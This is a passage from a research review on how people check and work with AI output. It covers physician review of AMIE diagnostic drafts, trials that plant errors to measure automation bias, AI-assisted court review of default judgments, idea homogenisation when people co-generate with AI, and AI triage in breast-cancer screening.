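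The approval rate is a poor measure of whether reviewers caught the AI's errors. Reviewers approved 93.3% of the AI's messages, but the independent physicians considered the reviewer's decision appropriate in only 50% of scenarios. In another 43.3%, they thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately. This category could include both errors the reviewer missed and good content the reviewer made worse, so it doesn't show how often each occurred.

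Reviewers succeeded most clearly with confabulations, which are details that the patient never gave or that contradict what the patient said. The rate was 12.5% for the AI, 21% for the early-career physicians and 14.3% for the other clinicians. In one case, the AI missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely. Vedadi and colleagues found that reviewers consistently corrected such mistakes, although they assessed the edits qualitatively and did not count the corrections.

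Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing an AI case than different physicians in an earlier AMIE study spent on a full consultation by text. Differences between the two studies could explain part of that gap, and the comparison doesn't show how much time a clinic would save over spoken visits. Reviewers took slightly longer on the AI's cases than on those of the human groups, probably because the AI's notes were longer.

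### Why the restrictions may favour the AI

Vedadi and colleagues warn that their results are not a fair comparison of clinicians and AI, because they designed the workflow around the AI. Primary care physicians usually tell patients what they think and what should happen next. Medical schools also teach them to link each question to a possible diagnosis, so having to keep the diagnosis to themselves may have disrupted their reasoning. Nursing education puts more emphasis on a broad interview about the patient's experience, which may be one reason the nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better. They also had more years of practice than the early-career physicians.

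None of the clinicians were trained in text consultations or in applying the restriction. The AI follows written instructions well without such training and can easily write a long note, while busy clinicians learn to be brief. One measure of the interviews was how many of ten warning signs they covered. The AI covered 64%, compared with 40% and 52% for the human groups, but a good clinician wouldn't necessarily ask about all ten.

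The reviewers were also new to the task, and training might make their edits more useful. They could not contact the patient directly or use all the options they would have in a clinic. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employed all its authors.

### A live supervisor and 100 real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of AMIE with real patients, who may not behave like actors following a script. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients of a Boston primary care clinic chatted with the AI up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses, as suggestions to discuss with their clinician. Clinicians received the transcript and a summary but made their own diagnoses and plans, so the arrangement was closer to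 advice than to human review.

A physician supervised each conversation live through a shared screen. She had to stop it if the patient asked, or if she saw an immediate risk that the patient would harm himself or others, serious distress caused by the chat, or a potential for clinical harm. Afterwards she spoke to the patient and corrected any errors she had noticed.

The supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations but stepped in with remarks in three. In one they asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, in another they explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and in the third they corrected the AI's claim that a past operation was still to come.

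Even if no stops occur in 100 conversations, the true rate could be as high as about 3% (the upper 95% confidence limit). The clinic also excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health complaints, and patients needed adequate English and a computer. The rate could be higher among patients the study left out.

The final diagnosis was on the AI's list for 90% of the 98 patients who went on to their appointment, and at the top for 56%. Physicians who didn't know the source rated the AI's diagnoses about as highly as the clinicians' and found no significant difference in the safety or appropriateness of the plans. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

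These comparisons are hard to interpret. The clinicians could examine the patient, which the AI couldn't, and could read the AI's diagnoses first. The researchers took the final diagnosis from the patient's record eight weeks later, but in 52 of the 98 cases no test had confirmed it. If the AI's list influenced a clinician's diagnosis, the AI would look more accurate.

Brodeur and colleagues had no comparison group of similar patients who didn't use AMIE, so their single-arm study can't show that it made visits safer, faster or more accurate. The study also didn't save physicians' time overall, because one physician watched the chat and another clinician saw the patient. In 16 of 60 survey responses, clinicians said they hadn't had a chance to read the AI's output before the visit. A clinic that relies on someone reading the draft would have to set aside time for it.

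### Trials that plant errors

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports on another AMIE trial, in which cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the AI's responses and usually identified them when they worked with it. But physicians can't report errors they don't notice. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations.

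| Average score over six cases | No planted errors | Errors in three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points. These averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the planted errors affected only the other three, the top diagnosis in those cases was correct about 29 points less often before adjustment and 37 points less often after it. On that assumption, physicians still reached the right diagnosis in more than half of the cases with a planted error.

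The trial measured scores but not how many physicians accepted each error. Some may never have opened the recommendation. The comparison group had correct advice rather than no advice, so the gap in scores combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from correct advice.

Some physicians might give the planted wrong answer even without seeing the AI's suggestion, so assuming that everyone who gave it had accepted the suggestion would overstate over-reliance. A study would need to compare the count with how often physicians give that answer without the suggestion.

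The largest effect comes from an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Even very experienced readers rated only 45.5% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 19.8% and 79.7%.

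A warning can help if it directs attention to the right cases. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half of the physicians also saw the AI's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The traffic light also depends on the other models detecting the error. If they all make the same error, a green light could make the physician less careful.

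Feedback on results is another possible safeguard, but physicians may not learn from it easily. In the experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), an AI labelled fictitious patients as highly or barely sensitive to a treatment. Both groups responded equally well, but physicians who saw these results struggled to learn that the labels were wrong.

### What makes a draft checkable

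A reviewer needs something to check the draft against. In guardrailed AMIE, she can use the transcript to confirm, for example, that the patient reported a fever. But the transcript, like the Kenyan clinics' records, can't show what nobody asked about. To find that out, she would have to contact the patient, which takes much longer than reading a line of text.

**Example: a note with 40 facts**

Suppose an AI note contains 40 facts from a conversation, and the physician needs 30 seconds to find each one in the transcript. Checking them all would take 20 minutes, perhaps longer than if she had interviewed the patient herself. If each fact links to the relevant line and she needs six seconds to check it, the total falls to four minutes.

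With hypothetical numbers like these, a physician without links has good reason to check only what looks suspicious. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to corroborate.

Links help a physician check what the draft contains but not what it leaves out. To find an omission, she has to read the whole transcript or already know what the note should include. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI-written clinical notes, makes the same point. It also reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, so reviewers can be very effective at correcting errors they can see.

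An audit of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found one confabulation and six omissions. The confabulation was a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who reviewed that draft removed it, and the least experienced left it in. The omissions may have been less important, because physicians who wrote the same notes by hand left out the same item in 21 of 36 notes.

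A more serious omission occurred in the guardrailed AMIE study, where one of the AI's notes failed to mention that the patient might need hospital care. Reviewers often added this kind of advice to notes by both people and AI, which suggests that experienced physicians routinely look for some omissions. A form with a compulsory field such as "Does this patient need hospital care?" would make the gap visible to everyone.

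The amount of editing is a poor measure of how carefully a physician has checked a draft. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* found that, in routine use, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words in AI-drafted visit notes and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. An untouched note may be correct, or the physician may not have read it. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that when clinicians did make changes, they edited orders, symptoms and prescriptions much more often than style.

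An explanation can also give the reviewer something to check. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment with radiology cases, found that physicians corrected more of the AI's errors when it explained its reasoning. But explanations don't consistently reduce over-reliance, since a fluent argument can make a wrong answer more convincing. They are most useful when the physician can compare each step with the evidence.

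### Cited evidence for court reviewers

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether easier checking improves review in American courts. A court can issue a default judgment when the defendant doesn't respond. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives up to 30,000 requests for such judgments in debt cases each year, and its attorneys spend an average of about four minutes on each. The study audited 188 cases in which the court had granted the request and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller award, and 32% needed amendment before judgment.

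The researchers built an AI assistant that checks the debt collector's filings against seven legal requirements. People wrote these filings, and a person decides whether they meet each requirement. The AI advises that person rather than drafting the judgment, so the study is useful evidence about checking but not a direct test of AI-drafted decisions.

For each requirement, the AI first extracts relevant quotations from the filings, which average about 55 pages. Software then searches the filings for each quotation and discards any it can't find. The AI then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with links to the remaining quotations. This prevents invented quotations, but the AI can still draw a wrong conclusion from a real one.

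Sixty-six law students reviewed cases after 80 minutes of training, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Average accuracy on each requirement was 5.3 percentage points higher with the assistant (a 6.0% relative increase). The students also spent 12.8 seconds (25.9%) less on each requirement, or about a minute and a half less per case. Their confidence was 2.2 points higher on a 100-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant.

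| Type of defect | Defective cases | Detected without AI | Detected with AI | Sound cases passed without AI | Sound cases passed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should prevent the judgment | 11 | 73% | 82% | 82% | 91% |
| Should reduce the amount | 18 | 61% | 94% | 93% | 91% |
| Needs amendment | 44 | 86% | 89% | 69% | 82% |

The gain in sensitivity comes mostly from the middle row, where students detected 17 of 18 defects with AI and 11 without it. In each of the other rows, they detected only one more with AI. The reduction in false alarms was more general, with students using AI wrongly rejecting fewer sound cases in two of the three categories.

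Time savings were largest, at 30% to 34%, for requirements that involved searching many pages for a particular fact, such as the date of the last payment. Students can confirm a highlighted date much faster than they can find it themselves. Checking the chain of companies that had owned the debt also required reasoning about several documents, and the saving there was a statistically uncertain 18%. A quotation can show that a document records a sale, but establishing that a sale is missing requires looking through all the documents. Students detected only half of the six defects in this chain, with or without the AI.

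Average accuracy across the seven requirements was about 88% for students alone, 93% for the AI alone and 94% for students with the AI. Students with the AI did slightly better than the AI alone on six requirements and worse on one, but Worledge and colleagues did not show that the advantage was more than chance. Students caught most of the AI's wrong recommendations but accepted some.

The effect in a real court could be larger or smaller. Court staff know the work better than students but have less time. The students without AI also had a detailed checklist, and they rejected more defective cases than the court had. If a student hadn't finished a requirement within ten minutes, the website counted it as satisfied, which could penalise slower reviewers. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court.

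### When a citation supports a wrong answer

Citations can also make an error more persuasive. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with an AI answer that cited guidelines, textbooks or case reports. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

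The physicians also judged whether each source supported the AI's answer, which they had to do separately from deciding whether the answer was right.

| Situation | No source seemed to support the AI | At least one source seemed to support the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: adopted the AI's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: gave up her correct answer | 2 of 25 (8%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

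The AI was right on 93% of the questions where most raters saw a supporting source and on 66% of the others. But when apparent support misled physicians, they had little protection. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random, so physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been more willing to see support for it in the source.

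A reviewer who opens a citation may check only that the quoted words are there. To catch a misleading citation, she also has to check whether the source applies to this patient and whether other evidence supports a different conclusion. That takes longer than following a link, and an AI that selects only supporting passages doesn't help her do this.

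## People and AI generate options together

A physician who reviews an AI's draft works mostly with the options already in it. In co-generation, she and the AI may find options that neither would have found alone. But people who all work with the same AI may arrive at the same few ideas. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, the result for creation tasks was inconclusive and concerned performance rather than the range of options people considered, so it doesn't show which happens.

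### Measuring the range of options

There are three main ways to measure range:

- Count the distinct options, after grouping those that mean the same thing.
- Calculate how similar different people's options are. Software turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b is (a · b) / (|a| × |b|). It is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. Researchers often define diversity as 1 minus the average similarity.
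- Check whether the best option appears at all, or a rare one that would matter a great deal.

**Example: four emergency planners**

Four planners at a hospital each list ways to keep it running through a long power cut, once without AI and once with the same AI system.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Options on each planner's list | 3 | 4 |
| Average rating of an option | 5 out of 10 | 7 out of 10 |
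| Options that all four planners list | 0 | 3 |
| Distinct options across the team | 10 | 7 |

With the AI, every planner has a longer and better list, but the team as a whole considers three fewer options.

The loss is most serious if a vital option disappears. Suppose the generator is likely to flood, so the best plan is to move intensive-care patients early. Each of the four planners has a 20% chance of thinking of this on their own. If they think independently, the chance that at least one of them lists it is 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁴, or 59%. If all four instead copy the AI's list, which has a 40% chance of including the early move, each planner's chance doubles but the team's chance falls from 59% to 40%.

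These numbers are hypothetical. In real experiments, the size of the loss also depends on how researchers measure it. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) point out that embeddings reflect wording as well as meaning. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37 because they used different words. Two AI ideas for different products, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, scored 0.71 because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app.

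When Deng and colleagues compared ideas by category instead of with embeddings, people still produced a wider range than the AI, but the standardised gap was about a third to a half as large. Most of the studies below used embeddings, so they may overstate how much AI narrows the range of ideas.

### Better stories that resemble each other

In the best-known experiment on this trade-off, 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults (Doshi and Hauser, 2024, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*). One group wrote without AI, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence starting idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Of those with access, 88% requested at least one idea.

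Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had used AI. "Usefulness" here means how suitable a story was for its audience and how likely it was to become a publishable book.

| Change compared with writers without AI | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, on a 100-point scale | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

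The increase in similarity equals about a tenth of the range of the unaided stories' scores, which spanned only 8.1 points. Stories by writers with access to AI were also about 5% more similar to the AI's ideas than unaided stories were, which suggests that the writers anchored on those ideas.

Writers who scored lowest on a word-association test of creativity gained most from the AI, and those who scored highest gained little. Doshi and Hauser compare their findings to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using the AI but readers get less variety overall.

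A follow-up, *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation*, attributes the trade-off partly to how the original experiment generated its ideas. The follow-up used ten AI personas to write 300 story plots. Writers who each start from a different kind of plot can anchor on it without producing similar stories.

### Toys and everyday objects

*ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) reanalysed earlier experiments by Lee and Chung. Each participant had submitted one idea for a task such as choosing a gift or designing a toy, using ChatGPT, web search or neither. In the original analysis, ChatGPT users' ideas were more original and useful than those of the other participants.

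The new analysis compared the ideas with each other. The most striking result came from a task to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, where 94% of the ChatGPT users' ideas shared concepts with others, according to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*. Nine people gave their toy the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Penn Today, a University of Pennsylvania news site, reports that the ideas of people working alone were all unique.

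These figures come from one task using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and should not serve as an estimate for brainstorming in general. Axios' *Study* (2025) reports that GPT-4 produced more varied ideas than GPT-3.5 but still far fewer distinct ones than people did.

The similarity does not always appear. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024) gave 460 people two minutes per object to list unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a shoe or a tyre. For the first three objects, one group saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, another saw seven general strategies from the same model, and a third had no AI. Everyone then worked on a fourth object without help.

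While participants could see the AI's ideas, their own ideas were no more similar across the group than those of people without AI. One likely reason is that the software drew each list of seven at random from 20 ideas, so participants saw different suggestions. Another is that participants seem to have preferred their own ideas, although the AI's scored nearly half a point higher for originality on a five-point scale.

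The strategies had a more lasting effect. On the fourth object, people who had seen strategies produced less original and more similar ideas than people who had never had AI help. A shared way of thinking can therefore narrow a group's ideas even when the AI suggests no answers and people no longer use it.

### Newer models and varied prompts

A newer model doesn't necessarily offer a wider range of ideas. Deng and colleagues collected ten ideas for fitness products from each of 99 people and each of 99 separate GPT-4o sessions. They sorted every idea by the kind of fitness involved, the psychological need it met and the form of the product. These three dimensions had 28 categories in total, which made 810 combinations possible.

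People covered 208 combinations and GPT-4o covered 89. But a single GPT-4o session explored about as widely as a single person, and in both cases each further idea added about one new category. The main difference was in their starting points, which were similar across AI sessions but varied between people because of their different experiences.

The researchers then tried two remedies. The first gave each session a persona from a random collection of ordinary people, such as a retired politician or an ink chemist. This raised the total to 208 combinations, the same number that humans produced. Personas of famous fitness entrepreneurs produced fewer, 164, perhaps because the model associates them with similar ideas.

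The second remedy asked the model to write ten short titles, make them bolder and more distinct, and only then expand them into full ideas. Some human participants followed a similar procedure. The results below use 83 people or sessions in each group:

| Source of the ideas | Distinct combinations |
|---|---|
| People | 196 |
| People who revised short titles | 184 |
| GPT-4o | 85 |
| GPT-4o with revised titles | 152 |
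| GPT-4o with personas and revised titles | 240 |

With both remedies, the AI covered 22% more combinations than people did. Revising titles on top of using personas added less when the model produced its ideas one at a time. The study measured the range of ideas, not whether the products would work or sell.

When Deng and colleagues repeated the work with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, its default range of ideas was even narrower than GPT-4o's. The first ideas from ten sessions covered an average of 4.2 categories, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.3 for ten people. Each idea has three categories, so ten identical ideas would cover three. Combining personas with revised titles still gave the widest range of any method with the newer model. Users therefore have to ask for variety, because a more capable model may produce less of it by default.

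*IDEAFix* (2026) reports that telling models to "think outside the box" made ideas only moderately more novel and did not solve the problem of similar output. Meincke and Terwiesch, interviewed by Knowledge at Wharton, recommend varying the prompts and using several AI models. Several models may add variety, though the models could share gaps if they learned from similar texts.

### The AI's list first

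If an AI produces the first list, the person can anchor on it before thinking of anything else. Doshi and Hauser used this order in their story experiment. Starting with the AI's list takes the least effort, and weaker writers may benefit from a starting point.

*Timing Matters* (2025) tested the effect of when people start using AI. Sixty people wrote arguments supporting a claim, such as that excessive daytime sleepiness increases the risk of certain health conditions. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the others could use it only after writing at least three arguments alone.

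| Result | AI from the start | Own ideas first |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of ideas | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Similarity to the AI's ideas | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Average time | 575 seconds | 711 seconds |

People who started alone had ideas that were less similar to the AI's, and the difference was statistically significant. They may also have produced more ideas, but that difference narrowly missed significance, and the rule requiring at least three ideas could have raised their total. The variety within each person's list didn't differ significantly between the groups. The study therefore supports the claim that starting alone reduces anchoring, but not the claim that it widens the range of ideas. People who started alone also took over two minutes longer.

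Later editing can restore some of the variety lost at the start. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divided story-writing into planning, drafting and two rounds of review and revision. A different person or a separate copy of GPT-4 Turbo, by then an old model, carried out each step. Stories written entirely by people scored 0.53 for diversity, and those written entirely by AI scored 0.19. But readers rated the AI stories as more creative, giving them 5.10 out of 7 compared with 4.35 for the human stories.

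The researchers then gave people one role and left the others to the AI:

| Human role | Diversity of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Planning | 0.36 |
| Drafting | 0.28 |
| Reviewing the AI's drafts | 0.21 |
| Revising the AI's drafts | 0.40 |

Reviewers, who could only comment, had no detectable effect on the diversity of the stories. People who revised the text themselves had the largest effect, because they removed or changed parts of the plot and no AI edited their final version. Their stories had the lowest average creativity rating of the four groups (4.54), but this was not significantly different from the rating for AI alone.

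This suggests that a person who joins after an AI has drafted options needs the power to replace them, not just comment on them. An organisation that asks staff to review AI-generated plans may get much less variety than one that lets them rewrite the plans.

### The person's list first

A person who starts alone can list her own ideas before seeing the AI's. She may then anchor on them, and so may the AI if it receives them, as GPT-4o did with physicians' diagnoses. In Li and colleagues' experiment, human plans gave the AI more varied starting points, and much of that variety remained after later AI writing. Li and colleagues consider planning the best single role for a person because the resulting stories also received ratings close to those of the AI's own stories.

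What the AI does with the person's first idea matters as much as the order. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, asked 486 people to find new uses for car features such as cameras and sensors. In three of the groups, participants wrote an idea alone and then worked on it with GPT-4.1 in different ways:

- In the rewriting group, the model turned the short idea into a fuller and more original one, which the participant could edit.
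- In the suggestion group, the model offered alternatives and ways to develop the idea, but the participant did the writing.
- In the question group, the model used facts about cars and analogies from other fields to prompt alternatives, then asked questions about the one the participant chose.

Two other groups used an ordinary chatbot or no AI. Four people with experience in a car manufacturer's innovation department rated the ideas.

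Rewriting improved quality the most compared with no AI (by 0.55 standard deviations), followed by questions (0.36). Suggestions and the ordinary chatbot did not significantly improve it. But rewriting also made people's ideas more similar, with diversity falling by 0.09 from the first version to the last. Diversity fell by 0.03 with suggestions and rose by 0.07 with questions.

Having people first come up with ideas on their own can therefore lose much of its value if the AI then rewrites everyone's ideas. In a sample of 20 conversations from the rewriting group, 90% of participants accepted the new version without developing it further. Part of the fall in diversity may come from a change in style, since embeddings also reflect wording.

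The question group reported much more mental effort than the rewriting group. The suggestion group also reported more effort, but without a significant gain in quality, so asking people to think harder doesn't guarantee a better result. Maier and colleagues reached the same overall conclusions in a second experiment, in which 640 people invented products for students.

A person can also identify the problem and leave the solutions to the AI. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of product ideas, found that the ideas were more varied when people identified a specific difficulty for the AI to solve. Giving the AI varied, relevant starting points worked equally well, so the person's contribution may help mainly by varying the starting points.

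### Separate lists, merged afterwards

If people and the AI list options without seeing each other's lists, neither list can anchor the other. In the example of the four planners, the team working without AI had a 59% chance of listing the early move of patients, and the AI had a 40% chance. If those chances are independent, the merged list includes the option with probability 1 − (0.41 × 0.60), or about 75%. The gain will be smaller if the AI and the planners tend to overlook the same things.

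The person who merges the lists of options will keep a rare option only if she recognises its value. She may favour her own suggestions, ideas that appear several times, or whatever comes first. A summary of the most common points would leave out the options that only one planner thought of.

If an AI chooses the best entries from a merged list, it might discard good human ideas. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compared research proposals from teams of people with proposals from people working with AI. Human evaluators found no significant quality advantage for the AI-assisted proposals, but an AI judge favoured them.

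The closest evidence for merging in medicine is the study of mixed groups of people and AI models mentioned earlier. Its result is about accuracy, so it doesn't show how much wider the range of diagnoses became. Merging also requires people to do all their own thinking first, and someone then has to combine the lists.

### Taking turns

When a person and an AI take turns proposing options, each contribution can influence the next. An unusual suggestion from one can lead the other to new ideas, but an early idea can also steer the whole exchange. Anchoring can therefore occur at any turn and affect both the person and the AI.

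Evidence from interactive tasks is fairly encouraging. In *Two-Player Alternate Uses Test* (2026), people were about as original with a GPT-4 partner as with a human one. *FlexMind* (2025) describes a tool for exploring ideas with an AI. Twenty participants produced higher-rated ideas with it than with a comparison tool (3.18 against 2.59), without exploring a narrower range. The sample was small, and the range one person explores doesn't show how similar many users' ideas would be.

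*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) suggests why mixed groups can do well. In groups of people and Gemini 2.5 agents, people explored more widely while the AI developed promising ideas efficiently. Groups that combined Gemini 2.5 with GPT-5.1 benefited similarly from mixing, but did worse overall than groups that included people.

Taking more turns with an AI doesn't always produce more varied options. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* found that when an AI repeatedly refined product ideas, it converged on supposedly novel features such as scents. Rice Business reports that the creative gains from working with AI can level off when people use it mainly for quick answers or more ideas, and that exchanging feedback and testing ideas together can help sustain those gains. A team that takes turns could keep its members' first lists and return to them later,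 so that early options aren't lost.

### From stories to consequential choices

These experiments concern stories, arguments, research proposals and products, so they don't prove that AI narrows the options people consider in treatment planning, intelligence analysis, crisis planning or forecasting. Variety also has a different value in those settings. A publisher benefits from 20 different stories, but a physician needs only the few plausible diagnoses, including any dangerous one she might otherwise miss. Testing for a diagnosis that doesn't fit the patient could do harm.

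Some medical studies, including the nephrology trial, measured whether the correct option appeared on a list. For about a third of the real patients AMIE interviewed, its list included the final diagnosis but did not rank it first, so a single recommendation would have missed it.

Such results describe individual lists, so they don't show whether a team whose members all use the same AI considers fewer diagnoses, or whether that would be a problem. Similar lists are welcome if every physician lists the correct diagnosis because the AI suggested it. Cases in which the AI omits the correct diagnosis are more informative. Researchers could measure how often at least one team member still lists it in those cases, with and without the AI.

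When intelligence analysts and crisis planners make a decision, there is rarely a known correct answer to compare it with. Researchers could instead give teams past or invented situations for which independent experts have already agreed on the plausible explanations or courses of action. They could then count how many of these each team considers, and check whether it considers the unlikely ones with severe consequences.

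Average quality can hide the loss of such options. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* describes a study of ideas for a circular economy, in which businesses reuse materials. Evaluators often rated the ideas of one person working with AI higher in overall quality than those of a crowd. But the crowd's ideas were more novel, and most of the unusual ones came from people without AI. A crisis team that kept only the best-rated plans might never discuss an unusual plan that it later needed.

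### Miller's alternative to a recommendation

The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed that an AI give people evidence for and against several hypotheses instead of recommending one. They then compare the hypotheses and decide.

**Example: a breathless patient**

An ordinary advisory system might display "pneumonia, 60%". Under Miller's proposal, the physician would see something like this:

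| Hypothesis | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Fever and cough | Clear chest X-ray |
| Blood clot in the lung | Recent operation, sudden onset | No swelling in the legs |
| Heart failure | Worse when lying down | Normal heart ultrasound |

The recommendation gives her one answer to accept or reject. The table directs her attention to the clear X-ray and the recent operation, which she might otherwise overlook once she has pneumonia in mind. It also gives her specific facts to check in the patient's record.

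The physician can still anchor on the order of the hypotheses or on the one with the most evidence beside it. An AI that selects weak evidence against pneumonia would favour pneumonia without recommending it. The AI may also omit the right hypothesis if it chooses which ones to consider, and if the physician chooses, it may only help her judge her own ideas. Combining the proposal with separate lists would address this problem, because the AI could assemble evidence for every hypothesis on the merged list.

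The synthesis table in the trial by Everett and colleagues had a related format, but the AI had also ranked the diagnoses, so the trial can't separate the evidence's effect from the recommendation's. To separate them, researchers would need to give two groups the same AI, showing one group its recommendation and the other only the evidence. Planting errors in some cases would show whether the evidence also reduces over-reliance.

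The main objection is that comparing hypotheses takes time and attention. Three hypotheses with four pieces of evidence each make 12 items, which take two minutes to read at ten seconds each, plus any time the physician needs to check the record. That would be a large part of a short visit like those in the Kenyan clinics. A tired physician might also read only the first row, and would then be using the table as a recommendation again.

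A clinic could limit the extra work by using the table only when a mistake would be dangerous or when the physician's and the AI's separate lists disagree. The second rule would miss cases in which both lists omit the same diagnosis, so a clinic using it would still need to test some cases where the lists agree.

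## Dividing medical images between AI and radiologists

Extra checks take time, so a clinic may want to reserve them for the cases most likely to need them. Breast-screening programmes can do this by using an AI system's risk score to determine how many radiologists examine a woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breasts). Researchers have also studied a stronger form of delegation, in which the AI decides the clear cases alone and radiologists decide the rest.

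### Standard double reading

In standard double reading, two radiologists examine each woman's mammograms separately. In Germany, if either radiologist finds something suspicious, both discuss the images with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the group still considers the images suspicious, it recalls the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound scan (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The second radiologist may find a cancer that the first missed, and the discussion prevents some unnecessary recalls.

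Most of this work concerns healthy women. The German programme found 6.2 cancers per 1,000 women in the study, so radiologists made more than 300 readings for every cancer they found. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that European guidelines recommend double reading, but that several countries struggle to sustain it because they have too few experienced breast radiologists.

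### One radiologist or two

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a way to avoid most second readings. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describe the arrangement:

1. An AI system gave each examination a risk score.
2. Examinations with a low or intermediate score went to one radiologist, and those with a high score went to two.
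3. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images for the radiologists.

This combines delegation with advice. The AI's score replaces a second radiologist's reading for most women, and radiologists get the AI's marks as advice when they read the images. At least one radiologist still examines every woman's mammograms.

According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of examinations went to a single radiologist. For every 100 women, that means 110 readings (90 × 1 + 10 × 2), which is 45% fewer than the 200 needed if two radiologists read every examination. The researchers report a close figure, a 44% reduction in reading work, which suggests that they counted readings rather than minutes.

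The time saved could be smaller, because most of the eliminated second readings are of easy images. Suppose a radiologist needs 40 seconds for each of the 90 lower-risk examinations and 100 seconds for each of the 10 high-risk ones. Double reading would take 9,200 seconds and the new arrangement would take 5,600, a saving of 39%.

### What the Swedish trial found

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Radiologists may have overlooked such a cancer, or it may have grown after the screening.

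| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from an earlier analysis of the trial, which *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises. The differences in cancers found and in sensitivity were statistically significant. Sensitivity was higher across age groups and breast densities, and for invasive cancers, but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue.

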